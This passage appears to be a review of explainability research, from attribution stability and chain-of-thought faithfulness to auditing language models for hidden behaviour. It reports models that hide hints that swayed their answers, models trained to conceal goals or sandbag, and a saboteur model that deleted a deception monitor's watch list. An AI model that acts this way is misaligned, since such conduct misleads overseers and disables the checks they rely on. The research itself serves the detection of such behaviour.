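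Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a different result, about features that carry nearly the same information. They wrongly summarise the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both. For their own result, suppose two equally accurate networks are trained from different random starts, and one relies mainly on income while the other relies mainly on the ratio of debt to income. A faithful ranking has to put income first for one network and second for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A complete ranking, which here means one without ties, has to put one of the features first, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A proof checker has verified the argument.

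Feature rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 separately trained models reduced reversals to below 1%, but left some features tied. *Signal or noise?* reports a similar problem in networks that classify electrocardiograms. Attribution maps from networks that differed only in their random start had an average correlation of 0.52, although all the networks were accurate.

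How much this matters depends on the question. A researcher who wants to know what predicts repayment should not rely on a ranking that changes with the random start. But an explanation of why A was refused should describe the particular network that made the decision. If a retrained network relies on different features, a faithful explanation should change too. An average over 25 models would include 24 that had nothing to do with the decision.

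### When a language model explains itself

A language model can give reasons for its answer in ordinary sentences, either as a chain of reasoning beforehand or as an explanation afterwards. Researchers usually test these reasons by changing something the answer depends on and checking whether the reasons mention it, because they can't delete a sentence's "top features".

Anthropic published a well-known test in April 2025. The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer on average, so brevity was not the cause. In another experiment, they rewarded a model for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed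 to. It learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hints in under 2% of cases.

How often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on its type. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models acknowledged leaked answers 1–3% of the time, a user's opinion 17–47% of the time, and hints written as equations at rates that were often above 80%. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study of logic puzzles in which R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

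The result also depends on the classifier used to detect mentions of the hint. *Lie to Me* reported a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning from 12 open-weight models, all from cases where a hint had influenced the answer. The classifiers rated 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7% of the pieces faithful. A single percentage for a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and classifier were used.

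Whether people learn that a hint was present also depends on whether they read the model's reasoning or only its answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 such cases. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its preliminary reasoning but left it out of its answer. In another 11.8%, it mentioned the hint in neither.

### False or merely incomplete?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation that leaves out a hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. In their experiments on three small models, the hint test classified at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the same reasoning, including one that replaced it with three dots to see whether the answer changed and another that made the model unlearn individual steps. For some models, more than half of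 the reasoning that had failed the hint test was faithful according to these other tests.

They also sampled many chains of reasoning for each question. For hints from a professor, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints hidden in metadata, taking more samples hardly raised this chance.

The distinction between false and incomplete explanations is fair, but the sampling result is weaker than it looks. If each sample independently has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 will mention it with probability 1 − 0.87^16, or 89%. A user normally reads only one sample, which would omit the hint 87% of the time. The omission is also serious because the researchers count only cases in which the hint changed the answer, so a user who asks why the model chose A over its original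 answer does not learn the reason.

Planted hints are artificial, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoided them by asking models "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" in separate conversations. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of the arguments must be a rationalisation or a mistake.

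### Predicting the model from its own explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. An observer, here another language model, sees a question and the model's answer, and predicts the answer to a similar question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

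If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the score is 0.04 / 0.20, or 20% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. So the explanations contained information about how the models would behave, but they produced less than half of the possible improvement.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

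A good score doesn't show that an explanation describes the model's computation. In the experiment with ranked political posts, some people predicted the ranking well with the wrong theory. Random variation can also distort the results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model may answer the same question differently on two runs, so the edit may not be what caused a single changed answer. Karvonen and colleagues allow for this by sampling 30 answers to each version of a prompt.

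Researchers disagree about whether models have special access to their own reasons. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations predicted its behaviour better than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the effects on itself only as well as the other model did, so the experiment showed no sign of special access. The two experiments used models of different sizes and different tasks, so both results may be right.

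A model can also propose a counterfactual, an edit to the input that is meant to change the model's answer. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests these edits by running the model on them. Each check takes one query and needs no judge to interpret the wording. The study separately measures how much the edits overlap with the words that people marked as important, which tests plausibility.

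### How researchers check explanations in practice

*Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners on how they had evaluated explanations in a recent project. Respondents could choose several answers.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
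| Used sanity checks | 38.2% |
| Used quantitative metrics | 35.3% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |

In addition, 44.1% of respondents said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a challenge. The percentages are rough because there were so few respondents. Moshkovitz and colleagues also had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 56% of them as claiming to test faithfulness, but it did not assess the quality of the tests.

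The most common check, comparison with expert knowledge, tests plausibility. An expert knows how a decision ought to be made, and the model may make it differently. Dembinsky and colleagues describe the four possible cases:

| | Accurate explanation | Inaccurate explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model has sensible reasons | looks right | looks wrong |
| Model has bad reasons | looks wrong | may look right |

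When an explanation looks wrong, an expert can't tell whether the fault is in the model or in the explanation method. An explanation can also look right when both are faulty. Researchers face the same problem when they score faithfulness against data sets in which people have marked the "correct" reasons.

Suppose a lending model penalises applicants from one district, and a loan officer who doesn't know this reviews two explanations of a refusal. One names income and debt, and the other names the district. Based on knowledge of lending, the officer finds the first more plausible, but the second is accurate. Changing the district on the applicant's record and running the model again would show that the district affected the decision, whatever the officer expected.

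## Tests of whether explanations help people

An accurate explanation of a model may not change what anyone does. A loan officer who learns that a model penalizes applicants from a certain district might not make better lending decisions. Testing whether an explanation helps requires an experiment in which people do a task with and without it, and researchers rarely run one. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) cites a conference paper titled *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*.

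### What counts as help

Researchers have measured help on at least five different tasks. The table describes them for a loan officer.

| Task | What the officer has to do |
|---|---|
| Predicting the model | say which applicants the network will approve |
| Deciding when to rely on it | accept the network's advice when it is right about repayment and reject it when it is wrong |
| Complementary performance | together with the network, predict repayment better than either does alone |
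| Finding faults | notice, for example, that the network penalises one district |
| Auditing for hidden behaviour | discover something that a model's developers trained it to conceal, without knowing what to look for |

Doing well on one of these tests is weak evidence of doing well on the others. An officer who knows the exact one-line rule can predict every decision the network makes, but may be no better at spotting its mistakes, because the rule doesn't show who will repay. An officer who discovers the district penalty has found a serious fault, but still can't tell whether a particular applicant from another district will repay.

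Whether an explanation helps can also depend on who receives it. When Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weaker observer models predict that behaviour. But the explanations also contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong, and these misled stronger observers.

### More trust, better or worse decisions

Much of the field grew out of a research programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, started in 2016. According to Afroogh and colleagues, the programme's central aim was users' trust, and many studies still ask participants how much they trust a system or how satisfied they are with it. Their answers are weak evidence that explanations help people. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, cite several experiments in which merely showing an explanation raised trust, in one case regardless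 of the explanation's quality.

Suppose that the officer alone predicts repayment correctly for 70% of applicants. The officer follows the network's advice for a share q of applicants, chosen without regard to whether the advice is right, and decides alone on the rest. The accuracy of the two together is then

q × (network's accuracy) + (1 − q) × 70%.

An explanation that only increases trust might raise q from 50% to 90%.

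| Accuracy of the network alone | Officer follows half the advice | Officer follows 90% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75% | 79% |
| 60% | 65% | 61% |

A study would find that explanations improved decisions with the better network and harmed them with the worse one, although the officer has learned nothing about when to trust either. Even the 79% is below what the network achieves alone. Many researchers therefore prefer the stricter standard of complementary performance, which requires the team to do better than either the person or the AI alone. Fok and Weld point out that in one group of studies with positive results, the AI was much better than the people, and the team never did better than the AI.

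Other researchers aim for "appropriate reliance", and Fok and Weld distinguish two meanings of the term. Outcome-graded reliance means accepting advice that turns out to be right and rejecting advice that turns out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance means accepting advice when the AI can be expected to do better than the person. If the network recommends two loan applicants with identical records, and one repays while the other defaults, then by the outcome-graded standard the officer should have accepted the advice for the first and rejected it for the second, which nobody could have known to do. Fok and Weld therefore prefer the strategy-graded standard.

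### A path through a maze

Fok and Weld argue that, in a single decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem from scratch. Their main example is checking whether a maze has a path from the entrance to the exit. If the AI just answers "yes", the person has to trust the answer or solve the maze. If it also highlights a path, the person can trace it in seconds.

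Verification of this kind makes even a poor adviser useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that picks the right label for only 10% of images, with a thousand labels to choose from, and a person who is right 80% of the time. If the person can recognise a correct answer whenever the AI gives one, and otherwise works alone, the team's accuracy is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

A person who is right half the time would get 55% in the same way. Both people accept the AI's answer exactly when it is right, so their outcome-graded reliance is almost perfect, and this measure would not show the difference between 82% and 55%.

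An explanation can often help a person confirm an answer but not refute it. If the path highlighted in a maze runs through a wall, there may still be another path. Whether an explanation helps also depends on the exact question. Fok and Weld expect that a path to one exit would not help a person asked which of three exits is nearest, because the person would still have to find the other two.

The same format of explanation can allow verification on one task but not on another. If the question is where Einstein was born, a reader can check the AI's answer against a highlighted sentence from a trusted source that names Ulm. If the question is whether a film review is positive, the AI might highlight praise for the special effects, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The reader would have to read the whole review to find this out, which is the work the AI was supposed to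 save.

The lending case is at least as bad as the film review. The explanations of why A was refused a loan are all about the network, and nobody can check on the day of the decision whether A would repay.

### Twenty-nine earlier experiments

Fok and Weld tested their argument against 29 tasks from published studies, most of which used feature attributions.

| Did the explanation allow verification? | Team beat both person and AI | Unclear | Team did not beat both |
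|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The team beat both in the three unclear cases, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

The perfect pattern is partly a reason for suspicion, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, after the results were public. Some of their decisions are debatable. For example, two of the studies used multiple-choice questions about long texts, with written reasons as explanations. Fok and Weld classified the successful one, in which the reasons were interactive, as allowing verification and the unsuccessful one as not allowing it. The successes and failures also involved different kinds of task. Four of the five successes involved answering questions, but only one of the 21 failures did. The other failures involved tasks as varied as predicting who would commit another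 crime and spotting fake reviews. A stronger test would have other people rate how checkable each explanation is before anyone knows the result.

The fifth success was a maze experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations helped people rely on the AI more appropriately. The result fits Fok and Weld's narrower claim, since a highlighted path is very easy to check, though it is sometimes cited as support for explanations in general.

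A few studies in which explanations helped by exposing a glaring error are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has good reason to ignore it, even though the highlight doesn't show whether the patient has cancer. Fok and Weld accept such cases but expect them to be rare. A model often errs for reasons that look sensible, and it may be right even when its reason is bad. The doctor also still has to make the diagnosis from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

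### Random highlights

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalysed two of these experiments and estimated how much the explanations changed people's accuracy.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | words highlighted by LIME | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
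| Spotting fake hotel reviews | words highlighted at random | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Judging whether book reviews are positive | four kinds | 0 to +1 | all within −1 to +2 |
| Judging whether beer reviews are positive | four kinds | −2 to 0 | all within −3 to +1 |

The random highlights in the third row contain no information about the model's reasons, yet they raised accuracy by 7 points, and the intervals for random and LIME highlights overlap. Much of LIME's apparent benefit may have had another cause, such as people reading highlighted text more carefully. An experiment that compares an explanation only with no explanation cannot detect this.

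The 10-point gain is also compatible with Fok and Weld's table, which lists fake reviews among the failures, because people improved but the team still didn't beat the AI.

Guo and colleagues also cite a recent meta-analysis of several hundred results on AI-assisted decisions, about half of them with explanations. The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. This is a poor result for explanations in general, but it is an average over many tasks, so explanations could still help a lot on the few where people can check the answer.

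### Can an explanation help without making the answer checkable?

Guo and colleagues reject Fok and Weld's argument, on theoretical grounds. A program computes an explanation from the application and the network's output, so the explanation contains no information that these two lack. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how applications relate to repayment would gain nothing from it:

best expected score with application, advice and explanation = best expected score with application and advice.

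Explanations can therefore help only people who make imperfect use of what is already in front of them, as everybody does. From this, Guo and colleagues derive two checks that researchers can make before they test an explanation on anyone:

- How much better would the ideal reasoner do with the details of each case than without them? If the answer is "hardly at all", no explanation will help.
- How much of that improvement do people's unaided decisions already capture?

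For the book and beer reviews, the explanations added almost no information beyond people's own judgements. The researchers could have predicted the disappointing result from a pilot study without explanations.

In this framework, an explanation can be useful even if it gives little information about the right answer. For example, it might show that the network is unreliable for a certain kind of applicant, so the officer relies on other knowledge instead. Guo and colleagues conclude that verifiability is not the key property.

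Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok and Weld less than it seems. A highlighted path adds no information to the maze, so by the equation it has no value to an ideal reasoner. It helps people because searching takes effort, and Fok and Weld's argument is about that effort. They also already allow for explanations that expose a fault. Guo and colleagues add a way to measure how much room for improvement a task leaves, which a yes-or-no label such as "verifiable" does not provide.

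### Cooking eggs with three kinds of explanation

In *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do* (Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues, 2025), one of the larger recent experiments, 213 participants adjusted a simulated egg-cooking machine with six settings, such as the egg's mass and the altitude. An optimisation program suggested values that were close but not quite right. The explanations listed the settings to leave alone and gave a narrow range for each of the others.

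Each participant cooked three eggs without explanations and then three different eggs with them. A third of the participants saw the explanations as a bar chart, a third as rules and a third as sentences. All participants had up to five attempts at each egg, and after each attempt the machine reported whether the egg was undercooked, overcooked or perfect.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
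|---|---|---|
| Perfect eggs | 185 of 639 (29%) | 344 of 639 (54%) |
| Self-rated understanding of the recommendations, out of 5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Total trust score | 58.6 | 61.2 |

The paper's main figures are 32% and 59%, described as averages of each person's success rate. Everyone cooked three eggs in each part, so these averages should equal the overall shares, but they differ slightly. Success rose by about 25 percentage points according to either pair of figures.

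Some of that rise may be due to practice. Participants always did the part without explanations first, and no group cooked all six eggs without explanations. Chakraborty and colleagues chose eggs that needed different settings so that nobody could copy an earlier answer, but people could still get used to the machine.

The three formats did not differ significantly. But with 71 people in each group, a difference of about 10 percentage points in the success rate could easily have gone undetected, so the result does not show that format doesn't matter.

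Fok and Weld's argument would predict this benefit, since participants could check any answer by pressing a button and the explanation indicated where to search. The experiment doesn't show that participants understood the optimisation program, because it measured only whether they felt they did.

### Learning over many decisions

Fok and Weld limit their argument to single decisions, and concede that faithful explanations may help people form a better picture of an AI's abilities over time. They give the example of automatic exposure in cameras, which usually works well but makes mistakes in snow, so experienced photographers override it there.

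Explanations could teach a loan officer something similar. Suppose that newly qualified doctors tend to have large student debts but nearly always repay. An officer who learns that the network gives double weight to debt above 2 could work out that it refuses too many of these doctors, and start to overrule it. No single explanation would verify that a particular doctor will repay, but the officer and the network would do better together than either would alone.

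This limits Fok and Weld's argument, but there is little evidence about how often it happens. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) makes this point in its title. A suitable experiment would show people many cases with explanations and outcomes, then remove the explanations and compare their decisions on new cases with those of people who had seen the cases and outcomes without explanations. The two conversational studies that tested people after removing the tool came closest to this design, but their results conflicted.

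### Searching for a planted goal

Auditing a language model for hidden behaviour is a harder test for explanations, because the auditor doesn't know what question to ask. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors try to find it. In a 2025 game, three of four human teams found that a model had learned to exploit the systems that score its answers in training. Their methods included reading the feature lists of sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

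In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that played the same game. It found the goal in 13% of its runs, and in 42% when another program pooled the findings of many runs. Interpretability tools and a tool for searching the model's training data were important to its success. The success rates may overstate the agent's ability, because Anthropic had used the same game while developing it.

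A single game provides little evidence about which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It then made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

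| Tool, in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many prompts in which the model continues a plain text | 58.0% |
| Many prompts in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many prompts that supply the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Changing internal values to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are systematic ways of questioning the network without access to its internals. A second language model writes the prompts. Without that model, the same three methods did no better than chat.

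Whether the internal tools helped depended on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. For the easiest group, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models trained more strongly against confessing, the same tools lowered it by three to four percentage points.

One of the easier models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. With chat alone, the investigator discovered this in 1 of 16 runs. With SAEs, it did so in 8 runs, because they showed features related to AI governance, which the investigator followed up. A tool that describes internal values in words raised the number to 14, and two of the questioning tools raised it to 15. So internal tools can provide a decisive clue, but here questioning provided it at least as often.

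### When the evidence is there but nobody uses it

Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools often revealed relevant evidence without making the investigator more successful. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

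Guo and colleagues measured a similar gap in a small simulated audit. A language model stood in for a person and judged from SAE features whether another network had been trained on toxic comments. Three features contained nearly all the useful information, but they raised the language model's accuracy by only 2 percentage points, and five features raised it by 4. Guo and colleagues estimated that a better reader could have gained much more from the same explanation.

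### What if the model explains itself?

Whether tools that inspect a model's internals beat questioning it also depends on how accurately the model explains its decisions. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) controlled this in *Pando* by training 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule that used one to four of ten fields. Some models were trained to state their true rule, some to give no reasons, and some to state a false rule based on other fields. An AI agent saw ten decisions, with or without a tool's output, and predicted the rest.

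| What the model says about its rule | Result |
|---|---|
| The truth | asking the model did at least as well as any internal tool |
| Nothing, or a falsehood | gradient-based attributions raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points; SAEs, circuit tracing and another common tool gave no reliable benefit |

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what any tool can add:

gain in best possible accuracy ≤ √(I / 2).

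I is the information about the model's next decision that the tool adds to the model's earlier decisions and stated reasons. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. If the stated reasons already reveal the rule, I is zero and no tool can help. A gain of 5 points requires at least 0.005 nats.

The analysis suggests that gradients did best because their scores mainly reflected whether a field affected the decision. The other tools' outputs mostly reflected which field it was and what value it had, which the agent could already read in the question. The gains were still modest, even though small models and tidy rules made the conditions favourable.

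### Planted behaviour may be the wrong test

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues showed in *The Model Organism Lottery* (July 2026) that results from such games depend heavily on how researchers plant the behaviour. They gave small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models displayed it about equally often, but the success of four internal tools still varied widely. The tools often did worse when the quirk was part of the model's original training data than when the researchers added it afterwards, and worse still when the model learned the quirk from another model's answers.

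Karvonen and colleagues found that their tools gave no benefit on behaviour that nobody had planted. They also re-examined four published cases in which researchers had used an internal tool to explain odd behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. In all four, the language model Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the claim that the tool was needed to think of the cause, though the tool might still help an auditor choose between plausible guesses.

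### Two blind audits

Auditors can also fail by raising false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team had to decide which of five models were hiding some of their abilities. The team classified only one model correctly without training the models, and two when it could train them. Classifiers that read the models' internal values gave better evidence than prompting, but they wrongly flagged harmless models, and the team found the classifiers' results hard to trust.

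An audit in January 2026 had much better results on an easier problem. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage their developer's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless models. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours. The auditor's own summary and scores revealed only one saboteur, because averaging over about 2,100 transcripts obscured the evidence against the other two.

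The audit used no explanations of the models' internals. The researcher found most of the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. In one, someone asked a model to repair a crashing program that monitors other AI systems for deception. The model stopped the crashes by deleting the list of things the program looks for. Anyone who can read a few lines of code can check that this sabotaged the monitor, without knowing what happened inside the network.
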